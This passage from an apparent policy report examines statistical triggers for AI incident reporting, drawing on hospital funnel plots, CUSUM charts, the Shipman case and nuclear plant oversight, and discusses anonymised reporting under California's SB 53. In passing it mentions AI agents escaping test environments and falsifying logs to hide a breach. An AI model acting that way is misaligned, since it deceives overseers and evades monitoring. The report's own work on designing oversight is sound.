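Health services face the same problem when they compare large and small hospitals. Their usual tool is the funnel plot. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* (Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues, 2023) explains the method step by step. Each hospital is a point, plotted by size on the horizontal axis and death rate on the vertical axis. A horizontal line marks the target rate, often the average. Curves above and below the line mark how far the death rate of a hospital of each size could differ from the target by chance. The curves move closer to the line as size increases, forming a funnel.

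For incident rates, the curves are approximately

r ± z × √(φ × r / E)

where r is the normal rate, E is the exposure and z sets how unlikely a point outside the curves should be. Hospital audits commonly use two pairs of curves. A hospital at the normal rate has a 5% chance of falling outside the inner pair and a 0.2% chance of falling outside the outer pair. The per-developer lines in the example trace the upper side of such a funnel, from 1.0 incidents per million agent-hours for E down to 0.43 for A.

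The factor φ (phi) allows for overdispersion, where units differ by more than chance would explain. Setting φ = 1 means assuming that every hospital has the same true rate, which is rarely so because hospitals treat different patients and records are imperfect. Pavlou and colleagues warn that ignoring the extra variation flags too many hospitals. If φ is 4, the curves lie twice as far from the target as they do when φ is 1.

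The choice of correction affects who falls outside the limits. Pavlou and colleagues applied three methods that allow for overdispersion to audits of heart treatment in England and Wales. Among 41 hospitals performing cardiac surgery, the methods together found three outliers but agreed on only one. Among 88 hospitals performing a procedure to open blocked arteries, they found seven and agreed on two. So whether a result near the limit triggers an alarm depends partly on which reasonable model the office chose.

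AI developers are likely to differ at least as much as hospitals. One company's agents may mostly draft documents while another's make payments, and the second may have more incidents per hour without being any more careless. Widening the curves avoids a false alarm for the second company, but it also lets a careless company have more incidents before triggering an alarm. *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as 'in control'*, a study of Dutch intensive care units, notes that units inside the limits may still differ systematically. Likewise, staying below its line does not show that a developer is as safe as the others.

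### The CUSUM chart

A quarterly line takes no account of earlier quarters. E could have four incidents in every quarter of a year, 16 where four are normal, and never reach its line of five. The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, carries the excess forward. The method dates from 1954, according to Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*. For E, a simple version works like this:

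1. Start a score at zero.
2. Each quarter, add the number of incidents and subtract two. Two lies between E's normal count of one and the count of three that the office wants to detect.
3. If the score is below zero, reset it to zero, so that a long clean spell does not offset later trouble.
4. Raise an alarm when the score reaches four.

In symbols, the score after quarter t is S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + x(t) − 2), where x(t) is the number of incidents in that quarter. Suppose E's record over six quarters is as follows:

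| Quarter | Incidents | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 + 1 − 2 = −1, reset | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 + 0 − 2 = −2, reset | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 + 3 − 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 + 2 − 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 + 4 − 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 + 3 − 2 | 4, alarm |

No quarter reaches five incidents, so the quarterly trigger never fires. The CUSUM fires in the sixth quarter because the last four quarters had a total of 12 incidents, when four would be normal.

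| E's true rate | Average wait with a line at five | Average wait with the CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 273 quarters | 538 quarters |
| Doubled | 19 quarters | 14 quarters |
| Tripled | 5.4 quarters | 4.4 quarters |
| Five times normal | 1.8 quarters | 1.9 quarters |

The CUSUM gives about half as many false alarms and still detects moderate rises sooner. It has no advantage for a sudden fivefold rise, which usually shows up within one quarter. Even with the CUSUM, detecting a doubling at E takes three and a half years on average.

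A CUSUM can also be updated after every event instead of once a quarter. Sibanda and Sibanda tested this on births at Southmead Hospital in Bristol, counting babies with a low Apgar score, a quick rating of a newborn's condition. Among first-time mothers, the usual rate of low scores was 0.60%, and the chart was designed to detect a 50% rise in the odds of one. Each low score adds about 0.40 to the total, every other birth subtracts about 0.003, and an alarm comes at 1. On the 2005 records, the chart gave alarms at the 755th and 1,387th births, and the rate for the whole year was 0.81%.

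The chart's settings were deliberately sensitive. With no change in the true rate, it would give a false alarm about once every 1,730 births, and with the 50% rise it would signal after an average of 710 births. Raising the alarm threshold from 1 to 1.5 would lengthen these averages to 4,420 and 1,300 births.

### Harold Shipman

Harold Shipman was an English family doctor who murdered patients for more than two decades, mostly with injections of diamorphine. A public inquiry confirmed 215 victims and listed 45 more as probable (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004, *Shipman's statistical legacy*). That is about ten a year in a country with more than half a million annual deaths, so national totals could not have revealed the murders. The death rate among his own patients could have, but no one had figures for individual doctors.

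In *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003) used past records to find when an alarm would have been raised. Their test, which is closely related to the CUSUM, keeps a running measure of how much better a raised death rate fits the data than the expected one, and signals when that measure crosses a boundary. They ran it on Shipman's patients aged 65 and over from 1979 to 1997, on babies who had heart surgery in Bristol from 1984 to 1995, and on the adult patients of a team of heart surgeons in London.

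The test could have signalled trouble in Bristol after a national register of heart surgery for 1991 was published. The London surgeons' results did not differ significantly from what was expected. For Shipman, the alarm would have come in either 1985 or 1997, 13 years or one year before his arrest, depending on the data source and the doctors chosen for comparison. Even in 1985, it would have come after about 64 murders.

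A signal is much clearer when the data closely match the harm. In a 2001 review, Richard Baker counted the death certificates Shipman signed for people who died at home or in his practice, and compared them with the number expected from other local doctors. By 1998 the excess among patients over 64 was 175 women and 49 men, almost exactly the number of victims of that age that the inquiry later confirmed.

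These tests covered a doctor already known to be a murderer. A monitoring system would have to find him among thousands of others, so the inquiry commissioned a pilot. In *Following Shipman* (2003), Aylin, Best and colleagues used annual deaths from 1993 to 1999 for 1,009 family doctors in five English health authorities. They adjusted the CUSUM charts for patients' ages, unexplained differences between practices, and the number of doctors tested. Spiegelhalter and Best report that death rates varied more than 30-fold between doctors even after adjustment for age.

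The result depended on the size of the rise that the chart was designed to detect:

| Rise the chart was set to detect | Doctors who crossed the line | Of whom not Shipman |
|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations | 33 | 32 |
| Four standard deviations | 12 | 11 |

For the more sensitive setting, Aylin and colleagues estimated a 97% chance of detecting such a rise and a 5% false-alarm rate. Shipman's excess was at first smaller than either target. In *Could maths have caught Shipman?*, Thomas (2003) estimates it at about ten deaths a year in the early 1990s, or 1.7 standard deviations, rising to nearly 40 deaths and 6.6 standard deviations in 1998. According to evidence to the Thirlwall Inquiry, a later inquiry into the deaths of babies at an English hospital, the pilot's alarm would have come about 18 months before anyone raised concerns about him. It would have marked him as an outlier,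 without showing that he was a murderer.

Five of the 11 other doctors worked in West Sussex, and the local health service had to investigate them. *An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates* (Billett, Kendall and Old, 2005) found that the five did have between 45% and 139% more deaths than expected for their patients' age and sex. Two experienced doctors read the notes of 153 dead patients and found no evidence of poor care. The most likely explanation was that the five looked after many nursing-home residents. Death rates were higher for doctors who had more patients die in nursing homes, with a correlation of 0.95.

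That explanation has weaknesses. The registration data did not show how many nursing-home residents each doctor had, so Billett and colleagues could not calculate a death rate for those residents. They also point out that care in nursing homes can be poor. And in a quarter of the cases, the notes were too thin for either reviewer to say whether they would have signed the death certificate.

The investigation was slow and costly, and a national system would need many more. At the pilot's rates, monitoring the 27,000 doctors in England and Wales for seven years would flag nearly 300 innocent doctors on the less sensitive setting and about 850 on the more sensitive one. Spiegelhalter and Best thought monitoring was feasible with good data, but only as a "screening tool" that leads to cautious further inquiry.

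For AI developers, the equivalent of the nursing home is risky work. Unless the office knows how much of each kind of work a developer's agents do, it will keep investigating developers because their customers give those agents riskier work.

### Alarms in routine use

English hospitals have been monitored this way since 2007, when a unit at Imperial College London began running monthly CUSUM charts for 122 diagnoses and procedures at every general acute hospital trust (a body that runs one or more hospitals). *National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) reports 860 alarms up to October 2016, or about 90 a year. The unit sets each chart's chance of a false alarm at 0.1% over 12 months. With 122 charts for each of 154 trusts, chance alone should produce at most about 19 alarms a year if the charts work as designed.

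The hospital regulator pursued 154 of the alarms sent between 2011 and 2013. The trusts found care that could be improved in 69% of them, and in 25% they thought the failings might have affected patients' outcomes. Errors in recording diagnoses contributed to half. These results look far better than the West Sussex ones, but the trusts investigated themselves. Cecil and colleagues also did not compare them with trusts that had raised no alarm, and a review of two dozen sets of notes might find something to improve at almost any trust.

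The unit does not send a trust an alarm if fewer than five deaths were expected, which spares small departments from investigations caused by bad luck. Under the same rule, an office watching the five invented developers would never send an alarm to E, which expects four incidents a year, so it would suppress the alarms for which per-developer lines are most useful.

The system is also slow, despite its monthly charts. A median of 15 weeks passed between a chart crossing its threshold and the letter reaching the trust's chief executive, and a typical investigation involving patients' notes then took a year.

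### Who counts as a developer

The choice of unit to monitor matters as much as the threshold. When Spiegelhalter and Best wrote, the health service was considering registering patients with practices instead of individual doctors. A practice's chart would have combined a murderer's patients with those of his colleagues, making the excess deaths harder to detect. Monitoring companies that build and sell AI raises the same difficulty in several forms.

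Corporate groups are the simplest case. If a company trains a model and its subsidiary runs the agents, the incidents and the agent-hours may belong to different legal entities. Unless the office records both under one name, the subsidiary will have incidents with no comparable record and the parent will appear to have none. SB 53 already combines affiliates' revenue with the developer's own to determine which companies can be fined. Using common control as the test for triggers too would remove a reason to split a company to stay under a threshold.

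A harder case is a firm that fine-tunes someone else's model, training it further for its own purposes. Suppose the firm accounts for two million of the 40 million agent-hours on A's models, and its changes make incidents ten times as frequent. If the office counts the firm's incidents under A, A's expected total rises from 8 to 11.6, and A crosses its line of 17 in only 8% of quarters. If the office counts the firm separately, the firm's expected total is 0.4 in normal times, and its line is four. The changes raise that expected total to four, so the firm crosses its line in 57% of quarters.

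Counting each firm's incidents separately fails when the fault lies in A's original model. Twenty firms using that model might each have one or two extra incidents, too few to reach any threshold, while none appear on A's own record. So each report should name both the company that trained the model and the company that modified or deployed it, so that the office can total incidents by either one.

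The same applies to suppliers. Grouped by tester, all nine incidents from Irregular's faulty hacking tests would have been on one chart.

There may be no one to report incidents with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Matias and Zhang argue that because developers cannot observe these incidents, reporting should extend to everyone involved in deploying the models. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, an expert report that the state's governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) suggest monitoring the companies that host models. These companies can count downloads, or queries if they run the model for customers.

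A per-developer threshold could measure exposure by queries but not by downloads, because one download may lead to ten agent-hours or ten million, and the host will not know which. For models that people run on their own machines, the office would have incidents but no measure of use to divide them by, and it might learn of those incidents only from victims.

Bommasani and colleagues also caution against using "generic developer-level thresholds", such as the number of employees, to decide which companies a law covers. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a small organisation can build a highly influential model, and even OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had fairly few employees in 2025. A headcount rule would also cover huge companies from other industries that were only trying out AI. The researchers recommend choosing a measure that fits the law's purpose. For safety rules, they consider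 risk evaluations and observed impact promising but hard to apply in practice.

That caution concerns scope, which lawmakers settle before any incident happens. A trigger applies later and compares the covered companies' incidents with their exposure. A headcount rule could still defeat a per-developer trigger, because a small-business exemption would leave out companies like E, which has 5% of the pool's use. E's fivefold rise would then produce no reports to count.

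## Mixed triggers

A mixed trigger fires if either the pooled threshold or a per-developer threshold is met. The pooled threshold is better at detecting a rise in incidents spread across developers, and the per-developer thresholds are better at detecting a concentrated rise.

Running both tests with their existing thresholds would cause more false alarms than running either alone. The pooled trigger goes off by chance in 2.2% of quarters and the per-developer lines in 1.9%. Together they would do so in slightly less than 4.1%, because both sometimes go off by chance in the same quarter.

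### Dividing the false alarms

The usual solution is to set an acceptable false-alarm rate for the whole scheme and divide it between the tests. This works because, by the Bonferroni inequality, the chance that at least one test fires by luck is at most the sum of the tests' separate chances. The inequality holds even when the tests share data, as they do here, since every incident at E counts towards both E's line and the total.

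For the five invented developers, the office could raise the pooled threshold by two and the lines for A to D by one each:

| Record tested | Threshold when used alone | Threshold in the mixed trigger | Chance of a false alarm in a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | 30 | 32 | 0.81% |
| A | 17 | 18 | 0.16% |
| B | 14 | 15 | 0.14% |
| C | 9 | 10 | 0.11% |
| D | 7 | 8 | 0.11% |
| E | 5 | 5 | 0.37% |

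The chances add up to 1.7%, so the mixed trigger gives a false alarm in at most 1.7% of quarters. E keeps its old line and uses the largest share of the individual allowance. Raising its line to six would cut the chance of detecting its fivefold rise from 56% to 38%.

| Situation | Pooled trigger alone | Per-developer lines alone | Mixed trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed, one quarter | 2.2% | 1.9% | At most 1.7% |
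| Concentrated rise, one quarter | 13% | 57% | At least 56% |
| Spread rise, one quarter | 52% | 24% | At least 38% |
| Concentrated rise, within a year | 43% | 96% | At least 96% |
| Spread rise, within a year | 95% | 67% | At least 85% |

The main drawback is slower detection of the spread rise. Some moderate problems also become harder to detect. If D's rate triples, its own line detects the change in 26% of quarters instead of 39%. If A's rate doubles, the mixed trigger fires in about 40% of quarters, slightly less often than the per-developer lines alone (44%). An office willing to accept false alarms in up to 2.2% of quarters, the same rate as the original pooled trigger, could lower the pooled threshold to 31 and would then detect the spread rise in at least 45% of quarters.

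The mixed trigger also reduces the masking problem. Even when an improvement at A keeps E's fivefold rise from showing in the total, E still crosses its own threshold in 56% of quarters.

The office should give more of the allowance to the total if it expects incidents to rise because of faults that developers share, like the one in Irregular's hacking tests, and more to the individual developers' lines if it is worried about one reckless company.

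### Adding the evidence or taking the largest

Statisticians have studied a general version of this problem, in which many data streams arrive at once and a change begins at an unknown time in an unknown subset of them. The goal is to detect the change as quickly as possible without exceeding a fixed rate of false alarms.

The methods compare streams by their evidence: how much better the recent data fit a raised rate than the normal one, measured on a logarithmic scale. The CUSUM score is one way of keeping track of evidence. If W(n) is the CUSUM score of stream n, the rule proposed by Mei (2010), in *Efficient scalable schemes for monitoring a large number of data streams*, raises an alarm when

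W(1) + W(2) + … + W(N) ≥ b

where N is the number of streams and b is the alarm threshold.

Adding evidence differs from adding incidents because a CUSUM score can't fall below zero, so a good spell in one stream cannot cancel a bad spell in another. Suppose the five developers have 4, 6, 3, 2 and 5 incidents in a quarter, for a total of 20, which is exactly normal. For a single quarter's count x with expected value λ, the evidence is x × ln(x/λ) − (x − λ) if x is above λ, and zero otherwise. E's five incidents give evidence of 4.05 and the other developers give none, so the evidence adds up to 4.05 despite the normal total.

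Mei proved that this rule minimises the delay for every possible combination of affected streams in the limit where false alarms become extremely rare. The proof also assumes that the office knows what the data will look like after the change. At realistic false-alarm rates, the sum includes chance fluctuations from every unaffected stream, so when only one stream has changed, it is faster to raise the alarm on the largest single score.

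Nobody knows beforehand how many streams will change. The compromise developed by Xie and Siegmund (2013), in *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection*, is a mixture rule, which starts from a guess p₀ at the fraction of streams affected. It raises an alarm when the sum over all streams of

log(1 − p₀ + p₀ × e^W)

reaches a threshold. Here W is a stream's evidence since a starting time that is the same for all streams, and the rule uses whichever starting time gives the largest sum. The formula shrinks weak evidence much more than strong evidence. With p₀ = 0.1, evidence of 1 counts as 0.16, while evidence of 10 counts as 7.7. With p₀ = 1, the formula simply adds up the evidence.

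Xie and Siegmund compared the rules in a simulation with 100 streams, in which the average of each affected stream rose by one standard deviation. They set every rule to give about one false alarm per 5,000 time steps. The table shows the average number of time steps each rule took to detect the change:

| Streams that changed | Largest | Sum, common starting time | Mei's sum | Mixture, p₀ = 0.1 |
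|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 | 52.3 | 53.2 | 31.6 |
| 3 | 18.1 | 18.7 | 23.0 | 14.2 |
| 10 | 12.6 | 6.7 | 9.6 | 6.7 |
| 50 | 8.6 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 2.8 |

Taking the largest is the fastest rule for one stream but is far slower than the others for 50 streams. In every row, the mixture is at most about a quarter slower than the best rule.

Mei's sum is slower than the other sum because it lets each stream change at a different time, but in the simulation they all changed together. Xie and Siegmund point out that this flexibility could help if a signal reached different sensors at different times. A fault at a shared supplier could reach developers at different times, since they may use the supplier in different months.

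They also ran two mixture rules side by side, one tuned to changes in few streams and the other to changes in many. Each rule got half of the false-alarm allowance, as in the mixed trigger. With 400 streams and a change in only one, the pair took an average of 17.8 time steps to detect it, while a single mixture rule took 23.3. With a small change in 100 streams, the pair took 10.5 and the single rule 12.0. The pair's false alarms were somewhat rarer than the Bonferroni inequality guaranteed, because the two rules often fire together.

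These results apply only roughly to AI developers. The simulations used independent data with a bell-shaped distribution, while incident counts are small and sometimes come in clusters. With only five developers, a change at one already affects 20% of the streams, although a change at E is hard to see in the total because E is small. Computation is no obstacle for five quarterly counts, but it could be for an office tracking thousands of deployments. *Scalable SUM-Shrinkage Schemes for Distributed Monitoring Large-Scale Data Streams* (2016) describes Xie and Siegmund's method as infeasible for large numbers of streams over long periods.

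### Testing after every report

Quarterly tests give no result until the quarter ends, and their false alarms accumulate over the years. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that avoids both problems. It is meant to use people's complaints about a system, such as a lender's software or a vaccine, to find groups that the system harms more than others.

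For each group, the method compares two shares. One is μ, the group's share of all reports, and the other is μ₀, its share of everyone who used the system. The method tests whether

μ > β × μ₀

where β is how over-represented a group must be to cause concern. With β = 2, a group that makes up 5% of users is flagged once there is strong evidence that it sends more than 10% of the reports.

One version of the test works like a gambler's bets:

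1. For each group, the gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the next report will come from that group.
2. If it does, the money grows. If it does not, the money shrinks a little. The odds are such that the money can't be expected to grow unless the group's share of reports is above β × μ₀.
3. The test flags the group when the money has multiplied by the number of groups divided by α, the chance of a false alarm that the office accepts.

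With 29 groups and α = 10%, the money must multiply by 290 before the office flags a group. If a group is not over-represented, the chance of that ever happening is at most 1 in 290. The chance of any false flag across all 29 groups is therefore at most 10%, however long the office keeps watching.

The same test could treat developers as the groups and exposure as the number of users. In the concentrated rise, E has 5% of the agent-hours and 21% of the incidents, so its concentration ratio (share of incidents divided by share of exposure) is 4.2. With five developers, β = 2 and α = 10%, the test would need about 80 reports on average to flag E, which would take more than three calendar quarters to accumulate. E's line of five is faster, at 1.8 quarters on average, but it gives a false alarm about once every 68 years at E alone, and more often across the pool. In the spread rise, every developer's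 share of incidents stays the same, so every concentration ratio stays at 1. The test would never detect this rise, so an office using it would still need a test on the total.

#### Who reports

The method assumes that the office knows the makeup of the whole population and that reports arrive independently from a stable mix of people. Its hardest assumption is a limit on how much more a group reports per harmful event than the population as a whole. Dai and colleagues define a report-to-incidence ratio, the number of reports divided by the number of harmful events. If a flagged group's ratio is at most b times the ratio for the whole population, its true risk is at least β/b times the average. With β = 1.75 and b = 1.25, for example, that risk is at least 1.4 times the average.

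For AI developers, b could be large, because some search their logs for incidents more thoroughly than others. If E's reports per actual incident were twice the pool's average, its concentration ratio of 4.2 would imply a true relative risk of only 2.1.

#### Vaccines and mortgages

Dai and colleagues tried the method on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Researchers had already established that young men were at the highest risk. Dai and colleagues replayed the reports in the order they arrived, with 29 groups defined by age and sex, and every version of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 first. With β = 2, the gambling version flagged them after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021. A faster version that relies on an approximation would have flagged them after 34 reports, on 22 February. The gambling version flagged boys aged 12 to 17 after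 241 reports, on 8 May.

The replay shows that the method could have worked quickly, but Dai and colleagues had the benefit of hindsight. They looked only at reports mentioning myocarditis, and an office in early 2021 would first have needed a reason to look for it. They suggest that doctors' published case studies could have provided that reason.

The second experiment used 2019 data on mortgage applications at three large US lenders, with 115 groups defined by age, race and sex. The harm was the refusal of a loan to someone whose debts were low relative to their income. Nobody had filed reports, so Dai and colleagues simulated them under three assumptions about who would complain. These are the results for the gambling version:

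| Who reports a refusal | Reports needed, β = 1.2 | True relative risk of the flagged group | Reports needed, β = 1.8 | True relative risk of the flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants with low debts | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone refused | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly applicants with high debts | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

Misleading reporting triggered the alarm sooner, but for a less severely harmed group. The effect was stronger in the faster, approximate version. With β = 1.6 and mostly high-debt applicants reporting, that version flagged a group after 271 reports on average, but the group's true risk was only 1.05 times the average. A small increase in β multiplied the number of reports needed, so Dai and colleagues recommend starting with a low β and raising it.

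Few existing reporting systems do anything like this. According to *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025), many do not deliberately aggregate their reports, and these systems appear to have had little effect beyond the individual cases.

### Conditions that fire on one event

All of these tests need several events before they can detect a rise, and some events are too dangerous for an office to wait for another. The World Health Organization's (WHO) regulations require countries to report even a single case of smallpox, SARS or a new type of influenza that infects people. Countries must assess other events with a decision chart and notify the WHO within 24 hours if an event may be an international emergency, according to the text published by the Council of the EU. The WHO's system is a mixed trigger, with a short list of automatic conditions and a separate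 test for everything else.

Very rare events need such a list because counting them gives little useful warning. Suppose a type of catastrophe normally happens once in 50 years across the whole pool, or 0.005 times a quarter. The chance of two in the same quarter is about one in 80,000, so a trigger that requires two is useless. A trigger that fires on one has a false-alarm rate of only 0.5% a quarter. But if the risk rises tenfold, the chance of a catastrophe in any quarter is still only 4.9%, so the alarm would take five years on average and would come only after a catastrophe had happened.

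The conditions on the list therefore need to be precursors, such as the theft of a model's weights. If 20 precursors happen for every catastrophe, the pool normally has 0.1 precursors a quarter, and one a quarter after the tenfold rise. A trigger set at a single precursor would fire in 63% of quarters after the rise and in 9.5% of quarters without it. Those false alarms would still be worth investigating, because a theft of weights needs a response even if thefts have not become more common.

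Gomez and colleagues set three conditions for acting before anyone has confirmed harm:

- there is little time to intervene;
- severe, irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts;
- no single party can see both the danger and the harm that results.

Stolen weights meet all of the criteria, while an agent that fills in the wrong form meets none. If every control incident were on the list, the trigger would have gone off about 30 times between July and October 2026.

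Such a list covers only the events its writers thought of. It also works only if someone recognises that an event is on it. A laboratory can test for smallpox, but recognising a loss of control of an AI model may take judgement.

### Two levels of nuclear monitoring

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has monitored individual plants and the whole industry at the same time. Since April 2000 its Reactor Oversight Process has combined inspections with indicators that each plant reports, such as equipment failures and leaks of reactor coolant. The NRC colour-codes the results from green (acceptable) through white and yellow to red. In 2001 it added an Industry Trends Program, which tracked averages across all plants.

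Travers (2003), in *FY 2002 Results of the Industry Trends Program for Operating Power Reactors*, explains how the industry and plant levels fitted together. The staff fitted a trend line to at least four years of data for each industry indicator and investigated any significant worsening. To catch sudden changes, they also set a limit each year on how far an indicator should move. If a few plants had caused a trend, the staff passed it to the plant-level process instead of treating it as an industry problem. This division of labour is sensible, but it depends on the plant-level process detecting trouble at a single plant.

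#### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a pineapple-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid, which plants add to the cooling water to help control the reaction, had leaked through cracked tubes and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, not designed to hold the pressure, kept the water in. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later estimated that the plant could have run for two to 13 more months before the lid failed. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, called the damage the most serious safety issue at a US commercial plant since the 1979 Three Mile Island accident.

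Davis-Besse had received only green ratings since the new process began, and the industry programme reported no significant adverse trend for the fiscal year in which workers found the hole. Automatic emergency shutdowns had fallen from 2.41 per plant in 1988 to 0.44 in 2002. Even a sharp rise in problems at Davis-Besse would have been hard to see in such averages, because it was one of 104 licensed reactors. By the dilution formula, one reactor's rate would have to reach about 53 times normal to raise the industry's rate by half.

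Until mid-1998, the plant leaked about 0.06 gallons of coolant a minute or less from unidentified sources. The rate then rose to as much as 0.8, mostly because of a faulty valve, whose leak masked the one in the lid. After the owner repaired the valve in 1999, the rate stayed between 0.15 and 0.25, about 2.5 to four times its old level. But the NRC's limit was one gallon a minute for every plant, so the agency did not see the rise as a significant safety concern. A trigger based on the plant's own history, such as a CUSUM, would probably have fired.

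Other signs were never counted in any indicator. Staff cleaned boric acid from the air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, a job they had seldom needed to do before. Filters on the radiation monitors clogged hundreds of times. A company official said he had shown an NRC inspector photographs of rust on the lid in 2000. The inspector did not remember them and said he would not have thought the rust significant. GAO found that inspectors had not fully passed on what they saw, and that the owner's reputation as a good performer had led to fewer inspections and questions.

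Travers cites the hole as an example of the new and unforeseen events that will inevitably occur. That is hard to accept, because the NRC and the industry had known for about 30 years that boric acid could corrode reactor parts, and the agency wrote to plants about it in 1988.

An event at another company led to the discovery. In spring 2001, inspectors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks in the same kind of tube. The NRC asked the operators of similar reactors to inspect theirs by the end of the year or explain why they could wait. Davis-Besse's owner argued for a delay, and the NRC dropped a draft shutdown order and let the plant wait until mid-February 2002. GAO found that the NRC had no specific guidance on when to shut a plant down. Similarly, Anthropic searched its test runs after an event at another company, the Hugging Face breach.

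#### What the indicators could not measure

The industry programme ended in 2016. According to the NRC's *Industry Trends* page, the agency had never identified a regulatory action from the programme's results and expected other methods to reveal any bad trend. By contrast, a 2006 GAO review counted more than 4,000 inspection findings under the plant-level process since 2001, and found that the NRC had put 79 of the 103 plants under increased oversight. This favours plant-level monitoring but is weak evidence against pooling, because the industry was improving for much of that time and a good pooled test would have had little to detect.

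Neither level could have measured the hole directly, because no indicator recorded the thickness of the lid. According to the owner's records, workers had also cleaned the lid in 2000, but they had not finished. When GAO criticised the NRC, Travers replied that the auditors had overlooked how much the agency depends on operators to tell the truth, according to CBS News.

A trigger for AI incidents would have the same limits. It can't respond to an incident that nobody noticed, and Anthropic's break-ins went unnoticed for months. It also can't respond to a harm that no category covers, or to logs that an agent has falsified, as METR found after the Hugging Face breach. Better thresholds would not help, because these events are never counted. An office needs other ways to find them, such as inspecting developers' systems and reading samples of their logs.

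Inspections are easiest to cut when safety figures look good. In March 2026 the NRC voted to streamline its oversight process, citing clear long-term evidence that plants had become safer. This and other changes will cut routine inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*.

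## Publishing totals without names

An office can run per-developer or mixed triggers only if it knows which developer each incident belongs to. But offices that collect sensitive reports often publish only totals, without names.

One reason to publish only totals is security, since a report that explains how a model got out of its test environment could help someone repeat the escape. The California Legislature exempted AI incident reports from public records requests on the grounds that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Reports may also contain trade secrets, such as how a company trains and tests its models.

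Another reason to leave out names is to keep companies willing to report. The Frontier Model Forum argues that voluntary sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. Companies in California have recent reason to fear lawsuits. In November 2026 the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The Attorney General also enforces SB 53 and may pass incident reports to other agencies. Leaving names out of a published summary therefore protects a company from customers, rivals and private plaintiffs, but not from the Attorney General, who is the official most likely to sue it for the state.

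Competition law is a further reason, because rivals can get into trouble for learning too much about each other's business.

### California's annual summary

Starting on 1 January 2027, SB 53 requires the Governor's Office of Emergency Services to produce a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about critical safety incidents and send it to the Legislature and the Governor. The report must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The Attorney General must write a parallel report on what AI company employees have disclosed under the law's whistleblower protections.

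Three kinds of document are exempt from public records requests:

- developers' reports of critical safety incidents;
- their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally;
- employees' whistleblower reports.

The law does not specify which figures the summary must contain, so one number and a short paragraph might satisfy it. The office does not have to publish exposure figures, which readers need to calculate an incident rate. The summary also covers only incidents that the office has reviewed. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public, so the total may omit events that only outsiders noticed.

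In July 2025, an Assembly committee amended the bill to require the Attorney General to publish a single summary of incident and whistleblower reports, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The bill then counted unauthorised access to a model's weights even if nobody was hurt. The final law counts such access only if it results in death or injury, so the summary will cover a narrower set of events than the committee was considering.

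The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, a state register, gives 1 January 2027 as the first due date and listed no filing in August 2026. The office does not appear to have announced anything about the first summary's contents. By the end of November, no breakout in 2026 had clearly met the legal definition, so the total may be very low or zero. If it is zero, readers will know that no developer had a reviewed incident, but they could easily mistake this for evidence of a quiet year.

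Later totals may not be comparable with the first. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations would widen incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), and cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters. If the Legislature widens the definition, the total will probably jump even if AI systems behave as before. The office could avoid confusion by publishing counts under both definitions for a few years.

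### What the public and other regulators lose

A hospital choosing between agents from developer A and developer E would learn nothing useful from a total of 24 incidents. By contrast, federal data on self-driving cars identify the companies, so researchers could compare Cruise's crashes with Waymo's.

Other regulators lose the same information if they receive only the totals, but this is easier to avoid. SB 53 lets the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services send full reports to the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. That wording does not clearly include regulators in New York or Illinois, and it does not mention foreign regulators such as the EU's AI Office.

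Without names, regulators cannot add their totals together. If California and New York, whose laws cover essentially the same incidents, each published a total of three, the true number could be anywhere from three to six, because nobody could tell which incidents appeared in both. Regulators could solve this by exchanging names in confidence, but each additional office that holds the names makes a leak more likely.

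### Subtraction in a small pool

Removing names gives little protection when few companies report. If two developers have nine incidents between them, the one with four knows that the other has five. In the five-developer example, developer A can subtract its own eight incidents from the total of 24 and learn that the other four have 16 between them. If four of the developers shared their counts, they could work out the fifth's.

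Companies' own disclosures make it easier to work out another company's count from an anonymous total. Between 9 and 18 September 2026, Google was the only one of the four developers affected by Irregular's faulty hacking tests that had not yet disclosed its incidents. If an office had published an anonymous total of nine between those dates, anyone who knew that Google was the fourth developer could have subtracted the other companies' six and found Google's three.

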